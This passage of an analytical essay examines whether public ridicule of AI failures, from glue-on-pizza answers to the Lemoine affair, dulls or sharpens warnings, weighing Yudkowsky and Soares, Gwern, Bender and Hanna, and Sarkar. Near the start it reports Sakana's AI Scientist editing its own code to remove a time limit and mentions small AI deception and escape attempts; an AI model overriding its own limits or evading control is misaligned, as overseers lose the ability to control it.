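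Yudkowsky and Soares do not think Lemoine was right about LaMDA, but they note that science fiction had long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a bright red line, which good characters respect and heartless laboratories ignore. Real chatbots crossed the line early and for poor reasons, since their makers had trained them to imitate people. Companies responded by instructing the models not to make confident claims about their own consciousness. Yudkowsky and Soares call what the chatbots crossed a "dull reddish-brown line", and expect companies and governments to keep ignoring it as it slowly turns redder. They see the same thing happening with deception and attempts to escape control, which have already occurred in small, unimpressive ways. They warn that people can keep calling such behaviour cute until it is too late.

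One of their small cases is the "AI Scientist" of the Japanese company Sakana AI, a program that edited its own code to give itself more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why this was harmless. The program's coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. In this case the error was that time had run out, so the model removed the time limit. Alexander finds a boring explanation for each of several such cases, but worries about what they add up to. He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems try to hack their way out of their computers, and thinks of it much as people now think of Excel turning numbers into dates. He suggests that nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI has done it, and adds that he can't say this reaction is wrong.

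### The argument in five steps

None of these writers sets the whole argument out in order. Put together, it has five steps.

1. Early failures come from weak systems. This is mostly conceptual, because if a system were strong enough to do great harm and did it, people would call the result a disaster and not a warning. There is also an empirical bet that weak systems will show the dangerous behaviour at all.
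2. Weak attempts look inept. It follows from the concept of a warning shot that the attempt does little harm. Whether it also looks clumsy is empirical, and the tic-tac-toe program did not.
3. People find inept and harmless violations funny. This is empirical, and close to the benign violation theory of humour.
4. Repeated laughter fixes the category, so that people come to file a whole type of behaviour under jokes. This is empirical.
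5. People read later and stronger cases through that category, and respond less than they would have done otherwise. This too is empirical, and it is the step that would make the laughter dangerous.

Gwern comes closest to holding all five steps. Yudkowsky and Soares support the first two in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their supplement. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no stage at which a system is alarming enough to convince everybody and still weak enough to be safe. They also assert something like the fifth step when they predict that slightly better escape attempts won't be news and that competent ones will be "an old story".

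Much of the argument's appeal comes from its first two steps, which are hard to deny. But a person can accept both and still expect the jokes to do no harm. The claim that they do harm depends on the fourth and fifth steps, which the writers support with analogies and with examples chosen because they fit.

### Was the laughter a mistake?

Many of the failures people laughed at were harmless, such as the suggestion to put glue on pizza, and the Sakana program could not have escaped from anything. Someone who laughs at a feeble system because it is feeble has judged it correctly, and it seems unreasonable to blame them for what a different system might do later.

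Yudkowsky and Soares accept the premise. They say that the early incidents were small and the systems not scary, and in the Lemoine effect, people are right to dismiss the first alarm. Gwern replies with the comparison to a child, in which people's mistake is what they assume about the future. This is a good reply, but it works only if the later system has the same fault as the earlier one, as a man has the temper he had as a boy. That is plausible for the gullibility behind the glue answer. For Sydney's threats, it depends on Gwern's claim that Microsoft only patched over the problem, for which he gives little argument.

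The concession also leaves Yudkowsky and Soares in an awkward position. If premature alarms teach society to ignore later ones, then raising the alarm over a program that deleted its own time limit contributes to the Lemoine effect. Yet they list that incident among the warning signs and recommend reacting to the warnings people already have. They could answer that their case for stopping does not depend on any single incident, and that they describe the small incidents as small. Lemoine's claim about a particular chatbot was much bolder, and it was false or at least unsupported.

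### Was it the laughter?

People can dismiss a claim without joking about it, and Lemoine would almost certainly have lost the argument even if nobody had made fun of him. Marcus used a rude phrase, but he also explained that a language model can imitate people without feeling anything. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* reported a similar explanation from Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom Google had also fired. She said that such systems model how people express intentions in text and do not develop intentions themselves. Google said that it had put LaMDA through 11 separate reviews.

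Yudkowsky and Soares mention that people ridiculed him, but they define the effect only in terms of dismissal. Elsewhere they describe the world's response to warning signs as a "collective shrug", which doesn't necessarily imply amusement. In Alexander's version, the behaviour seems safe mostly because people are bored with it. He calls Bing's declaration of love to a reporter very funny, but he thinks people dismissed it because it seemed like buggy code. If he is right, something like the fifth step could be true even if the third and fourth have nothing to do with it, and people would have grown just as calm without the memes.

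People who hold this view could reply that ridicule deters those who would raise the alarm. Yudkowsky made most of this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), five years before the Lemoine affair. He wrote that the fear of looking foolish keeps people from acting on a possible danger. In a well-known experiment, students alone in a smoke-filled room acted 75% of the time, having nobody to look foolish in front of. Grace (2021), who examined the essay's claims, takes him to mean that worry about powerful AI will stay embarrassing until everyone knows that everyone else accepts it. Any engineer who saw the jokes about Lemoine had a reason to keep a similar suspicion private.

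The view that ridicule hides warnings seems more plausible than the claim that memes change what the public believes. It concerns jokes about worried people, whereas a meme about an AI failure, such as a picture of glue on pizza, doesn't embarrass people who worry about AI. It also predicts that people who are already alarmed will stay quiet, which a survey of how serious the public thinks the danger is could easily miss.

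### Lemoine's question came back

Machine sentience did not stay a joke for long, which suggests that society had not learned to ignore the question. In March 2023, *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient* (Bove, 2023) reported Lemoine's view that Microsoft's new chatbot was like "watching the train wreck happen in real time", so he still had access to the press after being a laughing stock. Google had never dismissed the question as broadly as the jokes did. Its spokesman, quoted by *Fortune* (2023), said that today's conversational models are not sentient, but acknowledged that some people in the field were considering the long-term possibility.

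By the summer of 2026, Google and Anthropic were openly studying whether AI could be conscious. In *Blake Lemoine warned humanity that AI could be conscious*, a Ukrainian article that relays reporting by *The Washington Post*, Sizov (2026) quotes Lucius Caviola of Cambridge University, who recalls that everyone thought Lemoine was crazy and says the question is becoming less and less strange. A directory Caviola helped compile lists at least 46 organisations that work on AI consciousness. In *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious*, Faisal (2026) reports that Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who writes about machine consciousness, as its first in-house philosopher that year. Neuroscientists remain generally sceptical that present models are conscious or soon will be.

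So the alarm that gave the Lemoine effect its name is a poor example of it. Within four years, the company that had fired Lemoine was paying people to study his question. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they only said the alarm could not *easily* be raised again, and that four years is a long time in AI. They could add that a few dozen organisations are not society as a whole, and that the new researchers ask whether some AI might be conscious, whereas Lemoine announced that one was. These replies have some force, but each reduces the effect from a lasting dismissal of the alarm to a delay in taking it seriously. The case is also of limited use to both sides because Lemoine's alarm was about whether a machine could feel. Its return is weak evidence of what would happen to an alarm about machines that deceive people or break into computers.

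### What would count against it

Holders of this view also risk treating every calm reaction to a failure, whether a laugh or a shrug, as proof that people are missing a warning. But a calm reaction is a mistake only if the failure was a warning, and Gwern himself insists that calling it one is a conclusion, not an observation. He accuses his opponents of circular reasoning, but his own argument can be made circular too.

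The fourth and fifth steps of the argument can be tested. They imply that people who have seen many jokes about a kind of failure should judge a serious case of it less serious than people who have seen none. They also imply that, of two equally grave failures, the one that resembles an old joke should get the weaker response. The writers do not state these predictions, but they could adopt them. They would then have to give up the fourth or fifth step if the differences did not appear.

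If that happened, it would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less than Gwern's. They answer "Maybe" to the question of whether there will be warning shots, and they allow that a minor disaster could yet turn the public against AI. Their main example of a wasted warning is the COVID pandemic, which killed millions of people and in their view should have led governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses, whether or not a laboratory leak had caused it. Governments did not ban it, so a warning can be wasted without anyone finding it endearing. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the pandemic with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. On this account, the response to a shock depends mostly on whether people in government have a plan ready, and if they do, even a failure that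 everyone once laughed at could set off a strong response.

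## The view that ridicule is itself a warning

Other critics of AI want people to laugh at it more. They think jokes about chatbots show people that a heavily promoted product doesn't do what its makers claim. They also think the dangers worth worrying about are the ones such products already pose. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, mock AI companies on purpose and urge others to join in. The Belgrade ethnographers Trifunović, Mandić and Baković hold that the mockery strangers share online already works as a warning, although nobody intended it to.

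### Ridicule as praxis

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna trace their method to a group chat. In April 2022, they and two colleagues were wondering how to answer exaggerated claims about AI that were too long to take apart on Twitter. Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethicist who later commented on Lemoine, suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters talk over bad science fiction films. A few months later, Bender and Hanna did this live with a long blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They expected it to take an hour, but it took three sessions. These became a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which was still releasing episodes in October 2026.

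They call the method "ridicule as praxis", meaning ridicule as theory put into practice. They use it against hype, which makes a technology seem more than it is. In This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back*, an interview about the book, they compare ridicule to pointing out that the emperor has no clothes, and say of the emperor, "It is mid", slang for mediocre. One of their rude names for chatbots, "synthetic text extruding machine", also describes how a chatbot works. The program puts pieces of words next to each other in likely orders, without meaning anything by them. Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that she chose "extrude" because it is "a little gross".

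Ridicule is also meant to work through embarrassment. Hanna told KQED that hype depends on the fear of missing out, as when a manager worries that competitors will get ahead or a teacher worries that pupils will be unprepared for work. People are less afraid of missing something that their friends find ridiculous. Mulvihill's (2026) review of the book's last chapter, in *CBR*, quotes its advice that if a friend posts AI-generated art, readers should "troll the hell out of them" because such pictures are "cheap and tacky". Jokes also bring doubters together. Bender says that some listeners had felt like the only sceptic at work and were relieved to find others.

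The last step is refusal, where questions replace the jokes. Bender goes through these questions in *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025). What does the system automate, and could anyone get that output from that input? A recording of speech contains enough information for a transcript, but a photograph of a face can't show whether the person is a criminal. Who did the work behind the system, how did its makers evaluate it, and what can people do if it harms them? If the answers are unavailable, Bender considers that a strong reason to say no. These are good questions, and people can ask them without ridicule, though the jokes presumably help by getting people to listen.

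Bender uses the glue answer as a warning. When the parent of a young child asked how much children should know about chatbots, Hanna and Bender (2025) both said they would rather explain chatbots than ban them, and Bender suggested showing children some of the funnier failures to teach them that "it's all like this". She said companies will claim to have made a better version, but it will still be the "put your glue on your pizza machine" inside, and when it doesn't say something stupid, that is only by chance.

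This is close to the worry about the commuting answer, that an absurd error should make people suspicious of the plausible ones. But Bender's version is too strong. The glue answer came from one Reddit joke, and Google could make such answers rarer by relying less on forums. A later test found the summaries right about nine times in ten, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for medicine. A child who learns to suspect every answer equally will be careful but won't know which answers most need checking.

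### What they offer as evidence

In its introduction to the interview *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, 404 Media promises to explain why ridicule "works to keep big tech's claims in check". Elsewhere, Bender and Hanna draw their evidence mostly from their own audience. By September 2025 people had downloaded their podcast 250,000 times, with about half of those downloads coming that year, and Hanna thinks their book helped. She told Hendrix that educating the public had been "very fruitful", since readers wrote that they had been waiting for somebody to set these arguments out. She said educating policymakers had been "really awful" in the same interview, which took place on the morning the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI.

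Readers who had been waiting for the book already agreed with it. Bender compares the podcast to a vaccine. She says that most people had no immunity to AI hype in 2022, that many have since caught it, and that she now hears people in more and more sectors call it nonsense. But people also grew sceptical by using the products. To separate that effect from the podcast's, someone would have to compare listeners with similar people who had never heard of the show, and Bender and Hanna cite no such comparison.

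Bender and Hanna don't claim that ridicule works alone. Bender lists it beside solidarity and labour movements, and the firmest refusals that Hanna describes to Hendrix came from unions. The best known of these unions is the Writers Guild of America. Its members may have joked on the picket line, but they also stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and got limits on generative AI into their contract.

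Embarrassment probably does change how people behave, at least on the surface. Yudkowsky thought the fear of looking foolish keeps worried people quiet, and Bender and Hanna use the same fear against people who promote AI or use it casually. In both cases, the fear may only lead people to hide what they think or do. Someone whose friends mock their AI pictures may stop making them, or may just stop mentioning that they used AI.

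### The monster and the clown

Trifunović and colleagues asked how one technology could frighten and amuse people at the same time. They compared their collection of jokes with articles about an AI apocalypse, which they found by searching for terms such as "singularity" and "AI doomers". They drew on the theories of incongruity and superiority, and on a 1999 essay about horror and humour by the philosopher Noël Carroll.

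Carroll observed that the same monster can be terrifying in one film and funny in another. A monster frightens people when it is dangerous and also "impure", meaning that it doesn't fit their usual categories. A zombie, for example, is both dead and alive. If the monster isn't dangerous, only the confusion of categories is left, which theorists of humour have long considered a source of laughter.

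Trifunović and colleagues apply this to AI. A machine with a human or superhuman mind mixes the living with the lifeless, and stories about machines seizing control make it seem dangerous. But when ChatGPT attributes a poem by the Serbian writer Vasko Popa to somebody else, the monster becomes a machine with the mind of a clown, and the idea that it could develop into a threat to humanity seems funny as well.

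In the more original part of their argument, Trifunović and colleagues say that laughter can turn back into justified fear when people imagine relying on the AI they mocked, and that this can make them aware of the danger. For example, New York City launched a chatbot to advise residents on running a business. It falsely told owners that they could keep part of their workers' tips, fire staff who complained of sexual harassment, and serve food that rodents had nibbled. The last answer is funny, but it becomes alarming when one imagines eating in a restaurant that followed it. Trifunović and colleagues call ridicule an effective way to control risk, because jokes spread quickly and come from people who have used the tools, not from companies or experts. They also think it may lead the public to demand better regulation.

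All of this is interpretation of texts. They didn't ask anyone whether a joke had made them more careful, or observe what people did after reading one. The claim that ridicule is effective is therefore a hypothesis, though they present it as a finding in their conclusion.

The examples given by Trifunović and colleagues support this view unevenly. People seem to learn little from a six-fingered hand except a way of spotting fake pictures that will stop working when the software improves. They learn more from the New York chatbot, the lawyer with the invented cases and the newspapers with the invented books. But Trifunović and colleagues took those three from a list of famous AI disasters in *CIO*, a magazine for technology managers, rather than from the humour sites, and class them as humorous because of how people reacted. The warning may have come from the facts rather than from the laughter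 that accompanied them.

Carroll's theory supports their opponents equally well. The audience of a horror comedy is right to relax because the writer has removed the danger, whereas a joke about a real machine removes only the audience's sense of danger. Gwern's small child who threatens to kill people is a harmless monster of this kind, but his point is that the child will grow.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiment

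The only measurement of public worry that Trifunović and colleagues cite in support of their claim about ridicule comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It tested something else. Critics of AI companies often say that talk of human extinction diverts attention from harms such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people:

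- 3,000 Americans in February 2024;
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024;
- 4,800 Americans in June 2024.

One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

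The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would suggest that the headlines distracted somewhat from those harms. But the result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third, larger experiment. In that experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones and AI more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read, but rated the impact of the two about equally.

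Trifunović and colleagues say that their account of ridicule agrees with these findings. It does, in that the jokes are about everyday harms and the survey respondents worried about such harms. But nobody in the experiments read a joke, and the control group worried about those harms without reading anything.

The findings are less welcome to Bender and Hanna, whose 2023 article Hoes and Gilardi cite as an example of the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction. If such talk does not distract people, ridiculing it will not free much of their attention for other harms. Bender and Hanna could fairly answer that they were thinking of people in power, whose attention an online survey can't measure. Their book opens with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI kills us all.

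Trifunović and colleagues give the political example of the 2025 Paris summit. Its head dismissed apocalyptic risks, and the summit reduced all discussion of AI safety to a side event. They conclude that aggressively promoting the idea of an AI apocalypse harms the control of AI risks in general. One could equally conclude that dismissing the idea did the harm, since the organisers found catastrophe unbelievable, as these critics would wish, but did not give everyday risks more time as a result.

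### Unpaid testers and a spotless giraffe

People who post AI's errors can also claim to be unpaid testers. In a passage that Mulvihill quotes, Bender and Hanna come close to this when they describe bystanders as subjects in "informal beta tests" of Tesla's driving software. Trifunović and colleagues borrow a similar idea from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote that, with nuclear power and biotechnology, a whole society can serve as a laboratory while nobody is clearly responsible for the results. A pedestrian in such an experiment is more a test subject than a tester, but the people who posted Google's strange answers found faults that Google had missed.

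Posting silly answers is a patchy way to test the system, since people mostly post what is funny. Repairs also create a problem for Bender, who wants people to take each silly answer as a sample of the whole machine. If Google fixes the answers that people laugh at, the samples disappear and the machine looks better than it is. The posters have then improved the company's product and its reputation without being paid.

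Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who has blogged about AI mistakes since 2016, has probably thought hardest about how to learn from them. She started after computer-written recipes calling for shredded bourbon and chopped water made her want to try such programs on her own laptop. In Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, she says such glitches are a fun way to get "some intuition to take with you", because people remember a story better than a general statement that the software is sometimes wrong.

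Her best story is about a giraffe born without spots at a zoo in Tennessee in 2023. The previous known case was before the internet, so programs that label pictures had been trained on hardly any images of spotless giraffes, and they described this one as spotted. The story teaches people to expect mistakes when a system is given an unusual case, which is a more precise lesson than the one Bender draws from the glue.

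Shane also asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to answer questions as though it were secretly a squirrel. It could describe a squirrel's experience, but nobody will conclude that it was a squirrel. The joke is an argument against Lemoine's inference that a chatbot has feelings because it can describe them.

Shane sees a limit to this kind of teaching. She finds it "almost a shame" that newer systems write so coherently, because the garbled text was funnier and people now trust the systems enough to ask them what is poisonous. She mentions AI-written guides to mushroom picking that contain dangerous advice. Chopped water is obviously absurd, but a confident paragraph that wrongly calls a mushroom edible gives readers nothing to laugh at. As the writing improves, more of the remaining errors will be of this kind. Her jokes help most if people learn from them early and remember the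 lesson after the systems stop being funny.

### Unreliable today, dangerous later

People who think that ridicule hides warnings complain that it makes catastrophic risk look absurd, but Bender and Hanna welcome that effect. In their book, they call estimates of p(doom) cartoonish and based on fantasy. In *AGI*, an episode of the podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) dismiss *AI 2027*, a scenario about the imminent arrival of AI as capable as people, in the same way. They see prophets of doom and salesmen as alike, because both say that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about how it will end. On this view, warning that a product might kill everyone also advertises it, because the warning implies that the product is powerful. Trifunović and colleagues are gentler, but they too hold that ridicule expresses more realistic risks than fear does.

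Ridiculing AI as mediocre warns people about tools that do harm when they fail, but it does little to warn them about tools that do harm because they work. *The AI Con* describes both kinds in the same chapter. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because software had wrongly matched his driver's licence photograph to footage of a thief. In 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match. The chapter also describes apps that turn ordinary photographs of schoolgirls into fake nudes.

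Trifunović and colleagues face the same problem. One risk they consider serious is that new language models can give amateurs detailed technical instructions, including for bioterrorism. None of the jokes they quote is about this risk, and a model that made fewer mistakes would increase it.

One reply to this view is that a system can be unreliable today and dangerous later, or both at once if someone gives it enough to do. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public assesses risk, describes critics, including the editors of *Nature*, who want to set aside existential risk in favour of immediate risks. The reply to these critics is that people don't have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also note that the two kinds of risk need not exclude each other, and their participants worried about both.

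Bender calls arguments about what AI will be like later "citations to the future", and told KQED that people accept them for no other technology. Nobody excuses a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon because a later model will get 50. This is a good reason not to buy a bad chatbot, since a buyer gets the product as it is, but it doesn't justify ignoring a hazard, because people who plan for floods or epidemics have to think about ones that haven't happened yet. Bender and Hanna also think about a future hazard when they write that their main goal is to inhibit the next technology bubble.

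People who habitually deflate claims can also mislead themselves. In the birthday episode, a listener asked about Google's and OpenAI's claims to have solved most or all of the problems in that year's ICPC, a programming contest for university students. Hanna said she knew little about the contest, but she suspected that the training data had contained hints of the solutions and doubted that the result was a good sign of general ability. She may have been right. The way to find out is to ask how the makers evaluated the system, a question from her own book. Laughing at the claim doesn't help, because people can laugh just as easily at a true one.

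Bender and Hanna also care about humanity's future. Eye magazine quotes their complaint that people who profess concern for it should be working to cut carbon emissions, but are instead building larger models that use more energy. The charge of inconsistency is fair against some of them, but it doesn't show that their fears about AI are mistaken. The complaint also shows that Bender and Hanna are willing to act now on a partly future harm when they trust the forecast. They would say that climate forecasts, unlike p(doom) estimates, are based on data. In that case, the disagreement is about how good the forecasts of AI's abilities are, and a chatbot's advice to put glue on pizza is weak evidence either way.

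## The view that the jokes say little about what people believe

Someone who asks Google how many rocks to eat may only want a funny picture to send to a friend, and could hold almost any opinion of AI. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, bases his theory of AI jokes on this observation. Gwern and Bender, by contrast, treat the laughter as a sign of what people think about AI. Gwern worries that people who laugh at a chatbot will stop fearing it, and Bender hopes they will stop trusting it. Sociologists and folklorists have argued for much longer about whether jokes about disasters show what people feel.

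### The wrong answer was the one they wanted

Sarkar (2025) argues in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* that stupid AI answers are in a sense correct. People who ask how many rocks to eat each day already know they should eat none. They have read that Google recommends at least one small rock, and they want to see this for themselves and perhaps write about it. If Google has since fixed the fault, they are disappointed to get a sensible answer.

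Sarkar therefore separates two kinds of correctness. An answer is superficially correct, or S-correct, if it is right at face value. It is discursively correct, or D-correct, if it gives people what they want for the conversation they are having. "Eat no rocks" is S-correct but D-incorrect, and "eat one small rock a day" is the reverse. He doesn't think every joke is correct in some sense. Correctness comes up here because companies offer these products as tools for answering questions.

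A query becomes a joke in two stages. It crosses what Sarkar calls the private threshold when one person types it hoping for a wrong answer and is delighted to get one. It crosses the public threshold when so many people do this that anyone who sees the query can assume the user was joking. After that, Sarkar says, the answer has to be reliably wrong for people to keep sharing the joke. A blogger he quotes had made a similar observation, writing that people searched for advice on eating rocks only to make fun of Google's summaries, so the summary had "ironically delivered on the user intent".

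The joke also needs a victim, because the rock answer works as a comment on AI only if somebody might have asked in earnest and obeyed. Hardly anyone would, so the people who share it pretend together that such a person exists. Sarkar calls this imagined person the S-user and compares the pretence to theatre, where an audience agrees to believe in the play. He speculates that people see a little of themselves in the S-user, since otherwise the joke would just be cruel to those who can't tell truth from nonsense. He also borrows an idea from the philosopher Robert Pfaller, who noticed that people record television programmes they never watch, as if the recorder could enjoy them on their behalf. Nobody believes it can, but the recording still satisfies them because some naive observer might believe it.

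If Sarkar is right, a person can post "imagine if someone ate the rocks!" without thinking that anyone will, and the alarm in the post is feigned. But some naive users do exist, such as the hikers who trusted ChatGPT with their route. Sarkar acknowledges that a less obvious error can amuse some people and mislead others, and he leaves those cases, which probably include the rattlesnake advice, for later work.

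### How many Rs are in "strawberry"?

The word "strawberry" has three Rs, but in 2024 chatbots often answered that it had two. The usual explanation is that a language model receives text in chunks called tokens rather than as separate letters. People began asking each new model how many Rs the word has.

The S-user would be someone who needs a computer to count the letters in a fruit's name. Almost everyone who asks already knows the answer is three, so "three" is S-correct but gives them nothing to post, while "two" is D-correct. A person who has heard about the mistake and tries the question at home crosses the private threshold. The question crosses the public threshold once it becomes a standard test for new models.

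Sarkar rejects three common ways of excusing such answers. One is to blame the mechanism, as the explanation about tokens does. Another is to supply a context in which the answer would be right. For example, chatbots used to claim that 9.11 is higher than 9.9, which is true of software versions. The third is to blame the source, since the glue advice came from a Reddit joke. Sarkar objects that all three imply the user did something wrong, such as asking a meaningless question, and that none allows for a user who wanted the wrong answer.

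One of Sarkar's own examples doesn't quite fit his theory. In 2024 somebody posted a screenshot of a model counting the Rs correctly, with a caption saying its maker had achieved AGI (AI with general abilities like a person's). By then the right answer was funny too, which supports Sarkar's claim that nobody was asking for information but suggests that the answer doesn't have to be wrong once everyone knows the joke.

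A wrong answer can still be informative when the person asking already knows the right one. Teachers know the answers to their exam questions, but a pupil's mistake shows them what the pupil can't do. D-correctness explains why people ask about "strawberry", but whatever their reason, the reply was evidence of how badly these models handled letters.

### Spectacle, simulation or myth

Sarkar considers three theories of how the jokes relate to reality. The first is the French writer Guy Debord's idea of spectacle, in which people value images for their appearance and lose touch with real problems. Sarkar agrees that people value stupid answers for the attention they attract. But he doubts that the answers distract anyone from the ethics of AI or its effects on society, because many people are interested in those subjects. He concedes that people can use well-known blunders to dismiss such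 concerns: "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!"

This is a bigger concession than he suggests. The public can pay a lot of attention to job losses while the jokes still give some people a bad reason not to worry about them. His judgement that distraction is unlikely is also only an impression.

In Jean Baudrillard's theory of simulation, images lose their connection to what they once represented and form a reality of their own. Sarkar sees some of this in the screenshots, which don't represent genuine requests for information but may shape people's idea of AI more than its everyday uses do. But he thinks the distortion is obvious, and that "we may charitably expect" most people to distinguish a viral moment from a real development.

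Roland Barthes called an image or phrase a myth when it had acquired a second meaning that seems natural. On this reading, which Sarkar seems to prefer, the miscounted Rs stand for a larger message. That message might be that AI is fallible, that we are safe and in control, or that the person posting keeps up with AI news. A stranger can't tell which one a particular person meant, which is a good reason not to infer beliefs from jokes. But "we are safe" is a claim about danger, and Gwern would object to people spreading it whether or not they believed it.

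### Advice to researchers

Sarkar doesn't object to the public or the press sharing stupid answers, but he wants researchers to stop presenting them as examples of AI failure. He once watched a workshop talk, supposedly about responsible AI, that was little more than a series of screenshots of such answers. He argues that these examples take up time that could be spent on real harms, and that looking for them is a poor substitute for systematic methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. He adds that placing a silly example next to a real failure makes the real one seem less serious.

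That last reason fits poorly with the rest of his paper. If a joke can make a real harm look frivolous to experts, it could presumably do the same to the public. Sarkar doesn't explain why the public would be better at separating the joke from the harm.

He describes the paper as a humanistic essay. He worked out the argument between August and December 2024 using examples from that time, and warns that later failures and reactions may differ. He didn't survey anyone or count any queries. He asks how many people truly needed to know how many rocks to eat and answers "Probably zero", which is a guess, though surely a good one.

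### Thermometers and thermostats

The British sociologist Christie Davies (2007) argued more generally, in *Humour and Protest*, that jokes "are a thermometer not a thermostat", meaning that they indicate the state of a society but do not significantly change it. He was writing about the jokes that people in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe told against communist rule. Some scholars thought these jokes had weakened the regimes, and others thought they had helped the regimes survive by letting people release their frustration. Davies considered both effects extremely unlikely because nobody had ever shown that jokes affect a whole society. Davies (2010) went further in *Jokes as the Truth about Soviet Socialism*, writing that jokes have no consequences whatsoever.

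If this is true of AI, memes about glue on pizza neither calmed people nor alarmed them. But a thermometer does measure something, so Davies's view only partly supports Sarkar's. He believed the Soviet jokes had shown how few people thought the system was legitimate, at a time when most Western experts considered it stable.

Davies also knew that jokes are easy to misread. People told fewer political jokes under Stalin than under Brezhnev, although they had more to protest about, and Davies put this down partly to the danger of telling them. During the Second World War, the Czech government in exile received reports of anti-German jokes as a measure of resistance at home, but a historian later found that the resistance had been negligible. Even KGB officers enjoyed jokes about communism. Davies therefore relied on evidence of how joke-tellers otherwise behaved. By that standard, we can infer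 little about belief from the millions of views of the glue posts until somebody finds out whether the people who laughed went on trusting Google's summaries.

The folklorist Elliott Oring is more doubtful about reading moods from jokes. In *The Consolations of Humor*, he asks why someone who wants to know people's concerns would study their jokes instead of just listening to their conversations or reading their letters to newspapers. He answers that jokes are worth studying for the assumptions they reveal, which people don't notice they hold. The "strawberry" joke, for instance, depends on the assumption that computers are good at counting.

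### Jokes after Challenger and Chernobyl

Jokes about disasters are a closer comparison, because they concern danger. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded on live television and killed its crew, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. Within 90 minutes, friends had telephoned the historian Joseph Boskin with five jokes about it, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *‘Sick’ Jokes* (1986). That spring, students at Berkeley were writing down radiation jokes a day after news broke of the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

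Oring noticed that many of the Challenger jokes used brand names from television advertising, such as Bud Light and Head & Shoulders. He thought they were a fitting comment on news programmes that showed advertisements just before and after pictures of death. Davies's chapter in *Of Corpse* (2003) develops this into a general theory that broadcasters tell viewers what to feel about the deaths of strangers, and that people joke to escape the instruction, even if the deaths upset them. He thought the people joking were equally unlikely to be enjoying the disasters or coping with grief. If he is right, joking about a disaster doesn't make people calm or show that they already are.

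The Chernobyl jokes from Eastern Europe fit this theory well. In one, the May Day parade in Kiev has party activists in the front row and "radioactivists" at the back. The joke makes fun of official ceremony as much as radiation, and a person terrified of fallout could have told it.

Davies thought that such jokes began with television. Chovanec (2019) disputes this, citing Czech jokes about the sinking of the *Titanic*, and suggests that any widely shared news coverage can prompt them. If extended to AI, the theory would explain that people attached Steven Levy's remark that AI "can't be shrugged off" to Google's silliest answers because they were being told to be impressed. It would also predict jokes about anyone who tells them to be afraid.

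Other writers think that joking does change how people feel. The psychiatrist William Fry told the Los Angeles Times that a person who jokes about horrible news is trying to cope with it. Csaszi (2003), who studied jokes about the attack on the World Trade Center, holds that people take away a threat's power by joking about it. On this account, jokes regulate how alarmed people feel. Gwern fears this effect, but Fry and Csaszi were discussing disasters that had already happened, when calm could do little harm.

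The psychologist Walter O'Connell told the newspaper about a class on death and dying that he taught near the Johnson Space Center hours after the Challenger explosion. Nearly all his students worked for NASA or had relatives there, and he never heard them tell the jokes. In 1957, people all over Wisconsin joked about the murderer Edward Gein, but not in Plainfield, where he had lived. These stories suggest that feelings come before the jokes, and that people joke when a horror is far enough away. However, O'Connell said his students were silent both because they had already worked through their anxiety and because their community had too much of it. An explanation that covers both too little anxiety and too much is hard to prove wrong. People may also keep quiet out of decency. Nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ellis (2001), in *A Model for Collecting and Interpreting World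 Trade Center Disaster Jokes*, observed that Americans were suppressing humour because it seemed painful for survivors.

None of this evidence measures people's fear before and after they heard a joke, so it can't settle whether joking calms people.

### Failures that nobody asked for

Sarkar's account fits staged queries very well. Husk wanted ChatGPT to praise his silent song, and the former Google employee who asked how much glue to put on pizza knew what answer he hoped to see. The account also fits the fake screenshots, since a forger can write the desired answer without asking anything. But it fits the original glue answer less well, because someone who only wanted cooking help might easily have typed the search that produced it.

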